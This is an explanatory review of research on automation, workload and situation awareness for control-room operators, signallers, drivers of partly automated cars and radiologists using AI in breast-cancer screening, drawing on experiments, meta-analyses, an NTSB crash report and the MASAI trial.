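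Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting a realistic scenario. They had developed it as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure whose scores were related to those from the usual method. That relationship gives some support to the eye-tracking measure, but much less to the questionnaire, which records something else. Their complaint about double standards was stronger, because the meta-analysis had itself counted errors, such as following bad advice, as signs of poor awareness. Even so, their result shows at most that crews using more automation were better at judging which readings had mattered, not that they knew more about the plant when the valve stuck.

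#### What the operators thought

Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which agreed with the lumberjack claim. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators may have disliked the system because it was new to them, and that researchers run experiments because opinions can mislead.

Both explanations are possible. Professionals may sense that they are losing control of the situation before their performance suffers, and these operators might have performed worse in a harder scenario. Their workload ratings did not rise, which suggests that they were not keeping up their performance by working harder. Since they had little experience with the system, the simplest test would be to ask them again after some months of use.

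### What remains of the lumberjack claim

There is good evidence that more automation improves routine work. There is fair evidence that it makes failures harder to handle for people who have recently learned a task and suddenly lose the automation's help. For experienced crews, there is little evidence either way. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that designers cannot assume this effect will appear in a real control room, but they have not ruled it out.

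The two sides also disagree about what would count against the claim. Endsley argues that more automation makes trouble more likely, but that training, competing tasks and the display affect how likely, so it is not very surprising that a few studies find no effect. She suggests, for instance, that a display that made the automation's workings clear may have protected the nuclear crews. Skraaning and Jamieson object that the claim, as usually stated, predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its defenders should not explain away each study that finds no effect by adding conditions afterwards. A claim with conditions is more plausible, but researchers would have to state the conditions in advance, and designers would need to know a good deal about the plant to apply it.

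Endsley also counts problems with awareness or being out of the loop in 58 per cent of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. These cases show that experienced operators, not just students, can have such problems, but they provide no comparison between more and less automation.

A real plant may not have a single "degree of automation". In a 1998 study, Skraaning's institute had experts classify six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from simulator records, using the number of automatic devices at work, how long they ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification. Some airlines had a similar problem. According to a US working group on flight automation, they taught pilots fixed levels of automation but later dropped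 the levels, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other systems in ways that do not rank neatly from low to high.

A better test would make the procedure system itself fail, once and without warning, after a long period of working reliably. It would also measure routine performance and check operators' awareness during the scenario. Since each crew could be surprised only once, the test would need many more than eight crews, but licensed operators are hard to recruit.

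### Railway signallers: workload when trains are disrupted

Railway signallers do similar work, and one experiment measured their workload before and after a disruption. Signallers decide the order in which trains pass through junctions and stations, while separate safety equipment prevents them from setting conflicting routes. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box, in the box's training simulator.

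Each signaller worked for 30 minutes at each of three levels of automation that British signallers already used. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well they kept to the timetable over the full 30 minutes.

| Automation | What the system does | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Timetable score |
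|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Leaves every route to the signaller | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Medium | Repeats fixed routes; the signaller sets the exceptions | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High | Sets routes from the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload fell with each step up in automation, as Balfe and colleagues had expected, and this remained true after the platform closed. Their earlier qualitative research had found no reduction in workload during disruption. Compared with manual work, the most automated system reduced workload by 2.6 points before the closure but only 1.8 points after it, when the work was busier. Balfe and colleagues see the steep rise in workload under this system as a sign of Wiener's "clumsy automation". By their figures it is a mild case, since the automation still reduced workload at the busy time.

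Some of the extra work came from the automation itself. Signallers could not trust the system to route trains sensibly around the closed platform, so they blocked it by placing electronic reminders on the track display. The reminders are meant to protect a closed section, but signallers also use them to stop the system from making choices they dislike. They spent several times as long placing them at the high level of automation as at the other levels. They also had to become more involved quickly. Before the closure they had often sat back and watched, but afterwards they sat up and monitored the screens about as actively as when they worked by hand.

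The experiment does not test the part of the lumberjack claim that says more automation makes failures harder to handle. The route-setting system kept running in the rest of the area, the researchers announced the closure, and they did not measure situation awareness. They also could not separate performance during the disruption from performance before it. Real disruptions last longer and involve many more telephone calls than the experiment, in which the researchers deliberately kept calls to a minimum. The small difference in performance between medium and high automation was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better at the medium level. A simpler system might therefore give a railway most of the benefit at a lower cost.

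Results from a simulated nuclear emergency were less favourable. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared a computerised procedure that waited for the operator's consent before each action with one that went ahead unless the operator objected. With the more automated version, people responded faster to a second task, which suggests they had attention to spare. Yet they rated their workload higher, and changes in their heart rhythm also suggested this, possibly because an operator who must object in time has fewer actions to take but cannot safely look away.

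## Process plants: AI that recommends what the operator should do

In the nuclear simulation by Schreck and colleagues, the right procedure was already on the screen. In a real upset, the operator first has to work out what has gone wrong and which procedure applies. Several research groups are now building AI to help operators do this.

Each alarm in a process plant monitors one reading, so a single fault can set off many alarms as its effects spread, which engineers call an alarm flood. A typical nuclear control room may have over 1,000 alarm tiles among more than 8,000 displays and controls, according to a count cited by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The operator has to separate the alarms that point to the cause from those that follow from it, then choose a procedure and carry it out in time. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module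 for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists errors that can occur during this work, such as missing a critical alarm among the others, mistaking the cause or misjudging how much time is left.

A research group based mainly in Turin and Dublin has studied this work in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Nitrogen keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank. If the nitrogen stops while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, the pressure falls and air can get in, which may create a flammable mixture. The operator has to notice the alarm, find its procedure, switch the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and set the right flow.

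### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe the group's recommending system. It works in five steps:

1. An influence diagram, a network of probabilities based on expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, uses the sensor readings to calculate how likely each fault is. It can do this before the first alarm sounds.
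2. The diagram selects the action with the best expected result. The screen shows the probable cause and only those steps of the procedure that apply.
3. If a step needs a number, such as a nitrogen flow, a program trained for that fault by reinforcement learning supplies it.
4. The software compares the number with the range that the diagram considers suitable. If the number falls outside, the operator sees only the range.
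5. The operator acknowledges the suggestion and makes the change by hand.

For the second step, the diagram gives each action a value under each possible fault, weights it by the probability of that fault and adds up the results:

expected utility of action *a* = sum over all faults *h* of *U*(*a*, *h*) × *P*(*h*, given the readings)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readings indicate a 70 per cent chance that a nitrogen valve has failed and a 30 per cent chance that a pressure sensor is faulty. Switching to the backup supply is worth 90 if the valve has failed and 60 if the sensor is faulty. Waiting is worth 10 if the valve has failed and 100 if the sensor is faulty. Weighted by probability, switching scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 and waiting scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, so the system recommends switching. It would recommend waiting only if the probability of a failed valve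 were below one in three.

Reinforcement learning finds the number in the third step by trial and error. After each adjustment, the program incurs a penalty equal to the total distance of the measured variables from their targets. From many such trials it learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from making adjustment *a* in plant state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + *γ* × the best *Q* available in the next state]

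Here *r* is the immediate reward (minus the penalty) and *γ* is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A flow that restores the pressure quickly but then makes it overshoot would score badly, because the later penalties count too.

Cho and Lee's interface for a nuclear plant shows more of the uncertainty. It puts the most probable cause at the top, and the operator can open a list of alternatives with a confidence level for each, the readings behind them and the time left before the reactor shuts down. Cho and Lee include this information because diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and models trained on a simulator may do worse in the real plant. Their paper describes the interface's design but doesn't report a trial with operators.

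### Faster responses, but not fewer failures

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analyse data from 87 of them. Each participant faced three upsets:

- **Low complexity:** the automatic pressure control in the methanol tank failed.
- **Medium complexity:** the main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup was slow to start.
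- **High complexity:** a cooling fault caused an alarm flood. Only a colleague on site could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute mark.

The first of four groups had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had both of these and the AI. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

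In the two simpler upsets, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gain comes from the algorithm's early detection rather than quicker thinking, because time was measured from the start of the fault and the AI could announce a fault before any alarm did. The AI group also scored better on "overall performance", but for these upsets that score is just recovery time sorted into three classes.

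The AI made the consequences of the medium upset less severe, but the share of people who failed did not differ significantly between the two groups in any upset. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that AI users acknowledged more alarms. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment with a different decision support system, in which 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors when a computer helped them identify the right procedure for a nuclear plant.

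Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network (another network of probabilities) and a logistic regression. The table omits the simplest upset because almost everyone succeeded in it.

| Support | Medium upset: network | Medium upset: regression | Alarm flood: network | Alarm flood: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
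| Sorted alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The two models give different results for the alarm flood. In the network, people with sorted alarms and paper did best, and those with the AI did worse than both groups that had sorted alarms without it. In the regression, every addition helped. The regression uses a single coefficient for all four groups, which pushes its estimates in the same direction in every upset and makes a reversal hard to detect. The network can show a reversal, but the last two groups had 21 people each, so the gap between 36 and 31 per cent amounts to about one person.

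Sorting the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced failures in the flood (*p* = .034). That result needs to be replicated, because the researchers ran about 30 tests on each pair of groups, and one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

### Less workload, and perhaps less awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared workload with and without the AI. They report 47 participants, but their two group sizes add up to 48. Both papers use the same plant, upsets and public dataset, so the participants are probably mostly the same people as in the last two groups above, and the papers are not independent evidence.

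People with the AI rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX, on average. Their pupils were narrower and their pulses slower, which fits lower effort, but their skin conductance was higher, which usually indicates more arousal. Gaze maps show they looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues report these as differences between group averages, without significance tests.

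The AI group probably also scored lower on two measures of situation awareness. The paper's results and discussion report worse awareness, but its abstract and conclusion report better awareness, and the results section is more specific. The lumberjack claim would predict lower workload with lower awareness, but these data are too weak to settle that dispute.

The AI users who kept closest to the suggested values tended to recover faster and scored higher on one awareness measure. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested values as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. That makes sense if the AI is right, but it doesn't distinguish operators who understand the advice from those who simply obey it.

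### Which behaviour predicts a correct response

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict which operators would fail, using data that a control room can record without eye trackers or body sensors. In both models, the number of alarms and the type of upset were the strongest predictors. The time to an operator's first control action did not help predict failure. Faster reactions alone are therefore not enough to show that a plant would be safer.

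The network classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly and the regression 86 per cent. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The models may be less accurate as early warnings, because some of their predictors partly contain the outcome. The researchers counted alarms over the whole upset, and in the flood they defined failure as reaching a particular high-temperature alarm, so the count includes the alarm that marked failure. "Response time" in the flood meant how long the participant kept the temperature under control, which is close to the definition of success.

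When the researchers added questionnaire scores, self-rated awareness and NASA-TLX workload scores replaced the number of alarms as predictors. Participants filled in the questionnaires after each upset, when they may already have known how it had gone.

Abbas and colleagues built a different model, which used plant readings, alarms and the participants' actions. It identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8 per cent accuracy, often well in advance. They do not report testing it on people whose data had not gone into the model. No operator received its warnings, so the study did not test whether they would help.

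### Nuclear, power-grid and railway control rooms

Schreck and colleagues give more detailed workload figures in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*. With the version that acted unless the operator objected, ratings of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100. The overall NASA-TLX score rose only from 22 to 25, which could be due to chance. The participants were students working alone, and the results compare two levels of automation, so they don't show how workload differs between correct and incorrect automation.

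Watkins and colleagues report two experiments on the same type of simulator, the first of which used the same two levels of automation. They also found that more automation did not consistently lower workload. People who expected automation to be perfect had higher workload and performed less consistently. The researchers varied the automation, the workload and the type of task, but not whether the automation was right.

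*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a power line is about to overload, grid operators think of possible remedies and test them in a simulation. Each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has 8 minutes to choose, including any time spent checking an AI's advice.

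GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a working grid control room, offers operators several plans and leaves them to choose and act, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes software for German railways that suggests solutions to foreseeable conflicts between trains. Dispatchers usually have to telephone decisions to signallers, so the software could also save work by sending them digitally.

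There is much less evidence on how such tools affect their users. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) closely examined 25 recent studies, two of them on railways, and found that only 11 included a user-centred assessment.

### Student operators and correct advice

Watkins and colleagues note that in earlier work at their facility, novices and trained operators had similar workload on simple tasks that follow a rule. Using students is more of a problem when the task is diagnosing an upset, which isn't that simple. Students have much to gain from being told where to look and little experience to help them question the answer, so they may save more time than professionals would and catch fewer mistakes.

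None of the plant experiments above compared correct with incorrect advice, but a nursing experiment did. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge whether patients would need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, their performance worsened by more than 100 per cent, even though they could see data that did not support its prediction.

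The same risk exists in a chemical plant, although these percentages can't be used as failure rates there. The safety check in the formaldehyde system would not catch a wrong diagnosis, because the system uses the same diagram to set the acceptable range and to choose which fault to treat. The operator would see a number within the range and a procedure for the wrong fault. An experiment could test this by having the system misdiagnose one upset after several correct diagnoses.

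### What a single session leaves out

The students in Turin and Dublin used the AI for less than an hour. Plant operators would use it for years, and its effect may change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose researchers test four groups of operators three months into a trial, with these invented results:

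| Previous three months | On the test day | Upsets handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 60% |
| Without AI | With AI for the first time | 75% |
| With AI | With AI | 65% |
| With AI | Without AI | 52% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with continued use, 65 − 75 = −10. The global effect is their sum, 65 − 60 = 5, which is the figure managers need when deciding whether to buy the system for a plant. The skilling effect is the effect of previous AI use on people who then have to work without it, 52 − 60 = −8.

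A single session measures roughly the immediate effect. In this example, it would make the AI look three times as useful as it is after three months and would miss the loss of skill entirely. But it would underestimate the benefit for users who gradually learn when the AI's advice is good. Wang and Baiocchi model such users, as well as users who come to trust the AI too much and users who start ignoring its alerts. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

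If each person switches between tasks with and without the AI, what they learn on the aided tasks affects how they do the others, so a longer trial does not solve the problem. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times.

This study would be hard to run in a control room. Serious upsets are rare, so the operators would need regular simulator sessions over many months. The method also assumes that one operator's use of the AI does not affect colleagues' decisions, which is unrealistic for a crew that works together. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole crews to each condition, which would take many more operators.

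## Partly automated cars: the workload of supervising

Drivers of many new cars now supervise automation much as signallers and plant operators do, but alone and often without the training those operators receive. Two kinds of system steer the car and control its speed, and the driver's task depends on which kind the car has.

With partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in whenever the system misses something. With conditional automation, or level 3, the driver may look away and do something else until a warning sounds. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore shifts the job of noticing a problem from the driver to the system, which has to detect its own limits in time. Adaptive cruise control, an older aid, controls only the speed and the distance to the car in front, so the driver still steers.

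### A large drop in early studies

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 37 studies with 1,049 participants, at a time when few cars could steer themselves. All but three studies used simulators. Drivers rated their workload on a questionnaire, usually the NASA-TLX, or did as many small tasks as they could on a display inside the car.

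| How the car was driven | Self-rated workload, 0–100 (32 studies) | Display tasks completed (12 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 43.5 | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 38.6 | 112% |
| Highly automated | 22.7 | 261% |

Drivers rated their workload lower in highly automated driving than in manual driving in all 15 studies that compared the two. Adaptive cruise control made much less difference, probably because a driver who still steers has to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds. When the car also steers, the driver can look at a display for as long as they like.

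The 261 per cent figure therefore reflects drivers' freedom to look away from the road at least as much as a lower mental workload. In the few experiments where the extra task needed no looking, such as adding up the lengths of traffic jams announced on the radio, automation made no significant difference.

Drivers' awareness of their surroundings depended on how they used the attention that automation freed. Twelve drivers in a military convoy, told to look out for objects such as barrels and cones, spotted 47 per cent of them when the vehicle followed the convoy automatically and 39 per cent when they drove it themselves. In a simulator study, six drivers with visual tasks to do noticed 63 per cent of sudden roadside events with automation and 77 per cent without it.

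The review by De Winter and colleagues provides little information about the workload of supervising specifically. They counted any system that both steered and controlled speed as "highly automated", so their figures combine drivers who had to watch the road with drivers who did not.

### No drop for drivers who must keep watching

Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, covers only level 2 automation. It includes 41 articles reporting 47 experiments with 1,482 people. Each study compared partial automation with manual driving, and nearly half took place on real roads.

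The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive figure means more workload, more looking away or more side activity under partial automation. The paper uses the opposite sign.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| – drivers' own ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
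| – body measures, such as heart rate | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| – performance on a second task | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, such as using a phone | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| – in simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| – on real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Overall, supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it. The ratings lean towards the result of the 2014 review because of five studies in which drivers had another task to do, whether they were supervising or driving. They rated doing both at once as clearly less work with partial automation (a difference of 0.58). In the twelve studies without another task, the difference was 0.06 and could easily be due to chance.

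The result for looking away is the firmest. It was similar in simulators and on roads, and there was no sign that researchers had left null results unpublished. There was such a sign for workload, but unpublished null results would only bring the average closer to zero. The same problem is more serious for other activities, because the published studies could be exaggerating the effect.

The large effect on other activities in simulators also comes from only three groups of drivers. The seven groups on real roads showed no significant effect, perhaps because real danger made drivers more careful. But Vasta and Biondi point out that in most of the road studies, researchers watched the drivers or restricted phone use, so the road figure may be too low for ordinary driving.

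### Too much work, or too little?

An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In a road study by Kim and colleagues, eight drivers rated supervising as more work than driving. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the demands of monitoring the system for a long time. Drivers have to keep checking the traffic, the lane and the system, without the steering and braking that would otherwise hold their attention.

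In a study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers who knew the system rated supervising as less work. Yet drivers in the study responded more slowly on a second task, which usually suggests higher workload. Biondi has argued that slow responses can also mean that the driver has too little to do and their attention has drifted. An experiment in the 2014 review supports this. Drivers took 1.73 seconds to react to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds without, and many complained of drowsiness, although each session lasted only about ten minutes.

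The small positive figure for second-task performance in the table may come from overload, boredom or both. Changes in response speed during a drive don't identify the cause, because responses slowed more over time under partial automation in three studies but became faster in another.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload. Bored drivers look around or pick up a phone, as people do at a red light, which raises their workload again. This would explain why workload stays level while drivers look away more. It is probably not the whole explanation, because workload ratings were also level in experiments that gave drivers nothing else to do, although those drivers could still look out of the window.

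### From warning to stable control

When a level 3 car reaches a limit, the driver has to do several things in a short time:

1. Notice the warning and stop the other activity.
2. Look at the road.
3. Work out where the other vehicles are and what the car cannot handle.
4. Put hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals.
5. Choose an action and start it.
6. Bring the speed and the position in the lane back under steady control.

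The steps can overlap or change order, and drivers often need less time to get their hands ready than to understand the situation. At level 2, the car may give no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem first.

Researchers have mostly measured how long drivers take to start braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, published by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a meta-analysis of average take-over times from 129 studies at level 2 or above. The results varied so much that a single typical figure would be misleading. Drivers tend to take longer when the warning leaves them more time, which explains part of the variation. The activity they have to interrupt may also matter. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies activities by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind.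 Someone typing a message has to look up and free a hand before acting, while someone listening to the radio does not. Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers need the earliest warning.

A driver who reacts quickly does not necessarily recover well. Someone who swerves round an obstacle within a second may hit a car in the next lane that they might have avoided by taking longer and checking the mirror. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites several studies in which reaction time alone was not enough to judge the quality of a take-over, and examines how long drivers need to stabilise the car afterwards. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, too, the time to an operator's first control action did not help to predict failure.

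Long glances away from the road slow a driver's response to hazards even when the driver is steering. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after the driver looked up from a display, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 75 miles an hour, a car travels about 55 feet in that extra half-second.

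### A stopped car in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles an hour under BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The road was straight and lit, the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid it.

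The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system issues an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the timer, so the system classed him as attentive. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

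The car's own limits contributed. Above 65 miles an hour, its cruise control does not brake for vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention this limit. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to react to a stationary car in such conditions either.

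This limit is hard to discover by driving, because the rule does not cover a car that slows down after the sensors have detected it moving. A driver who has often felt the Ford brake behind slowing traffic could reasonably expect it to brake for a stopped car too.

Nobody knows whether the car's failure to brake surprised this driver, because he declined to give the NTSB an interview. If it did, the surprise came too late for him to avoid the crash. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB blamed distraction caused by relying too much on the automation, and did not describe the crash as a case of surprise. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor and the Honda driver's drinking as a possible one. Overreliance and a limit the driver did not know about could both explain the crash, since a driver who knew that the car would not brake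 would have had more reason to look up.

The board recommended that Ford's system add up short glances over a longer period. The system would still miss a driver who is thinking about something else, because a camera records only where the eyes point. After a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, investigators found that the camera system counted looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as looking at the road.

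A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by the NTSB, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance aids, such as emergency braking. The level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. They dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

### What drivers learn from experience

The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it for more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB judged him familiar with BlueCruise. Familiarity does not seem to keep drivers' eyes on the road. Vasta and Biondi found two studies, of 32 and 23 drivers, that compared people with and without experience of partial automation. In both, only the experienced drivers did more non-driving tasks when the system was on. In Stapel's study, only experienced drivers rated supervising as less work than driving.

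One interpretation is that newcomers distrust the system and watch it closely, while regular users come to trust it too much. The studies are small, though, and people who choose to buy such cars may already differ from other drivers. In a study of 30 drivers over six to eight weeks, people did fewer other things while driving when they could decide when to use the automation than when researchers told them which mode to use.

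These studies measured workload and attention, not surprise. Practice probably makes a system's everyday behaviour less surprising, as it seems to for airline pilots. It teaches drivers much less about rare events and may make them harder to see. In one laboratory experiment cited by the NTSB, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people judged the scenes with 80 per cent accuracy from glimpses of less than half a second. In another, only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. A driver whose car has driven for thousands of miles without trouble is much closer to the second situation.

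## Breast-cancer screening: fewer readings for radiologists

Screening mammograms are X-ray images that can show breast cancer before a woman notices it. The cancers radiologists look for in them are also rare. In southwest Sweden, radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women they screen. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

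Double reading still misses some cancers. In 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screenings, the earlier mammogram already showed highly suspicious signs. Double reading also takes up the time of breast radiologists, and many countries have too few of them. Several research groups have therefore tested whether AI can replace some of the second readings.

### How the MASAI trial divided the scans

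The largest randomised test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four Swedish sites, and only 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 either to standard double reading or to the following procedure:

1. An AI program, Transpara, gives the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of all scans at each level.
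2. A scan with a score of 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist. A scan with a score of 10 goes to two, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start and reads the scan. If the score is 8 or higher, he or she then switches on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests or refers a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

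The program also flagged the riskiest 1 per cent or so of women, and the researchers told radiologists to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so a difference in skill between two sets of readers cannot explain the results.

### Cancers found and missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that appeared later. A false positive is a woman without cancer whom radiologists recalled.

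| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings with AI and found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). An earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women had found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .052). Most of the 76 extra cancers in the full trial were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. The AI group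 had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the group screened without AI.

The interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, was 12 per cent lower with AI. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 35 per cent lower and 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher, so screening with AI met their criterion.

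The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Radiologists would have found many of them a round later, and some might never have caused harm. The improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent in the last row therefore comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the drop in interval cancers.

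All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI program, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Results could be worse with less experienced radiologists.

### Where the 44 per cent comes from

The figures in the 2023 safety analysis make it possible to rebuild the total for the AI group:

- 39,996 first readings, one for each woman
- 2,875 second readings of scans with a score of 10
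- 306 second readings of scans that the AI failed to score
- 3,168 readings at consensus meetings (1,584 meetings with two radiologists each)

These add up to 46,345, exactly the number Lång and colleagues report. In the other group, two readings for each of 40,024 women plus two for each of 1,576 consensus meetings make 83,200, close to the reported 83,231.

In general, let *d* be the share of scans that get a second reader and *m* the share that go to a consensus meeting. Then:

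readings per woman with AI = 1 + *d* + 2*m*

readings per woman without AI = 2 + 2*m*

In the full trial, *d* was about 0.079 and *m* about 0.038, which gives 1.155 readings per woman with AI and 2.076 without, a fall of 44 per cent. The procedure largely fixed this result in advance, because sending more than nine scans in ten to a single reader cuts the number of readings by nearly half, however hard each one is. The trial was needed to find out whether radiologists would miss more cancers, and whether those reading alone would become anxious and refer more cases to consensus meetings. They referred almost the same share as before.

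The saving also depends on having two readers for each scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each scan. AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8 per cent, but there was no second reading to remove. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 33.5 per cent reduction in reader workload with AI in Denmark's programme, which uses double reading.

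### Fewer readings, but how much less work?

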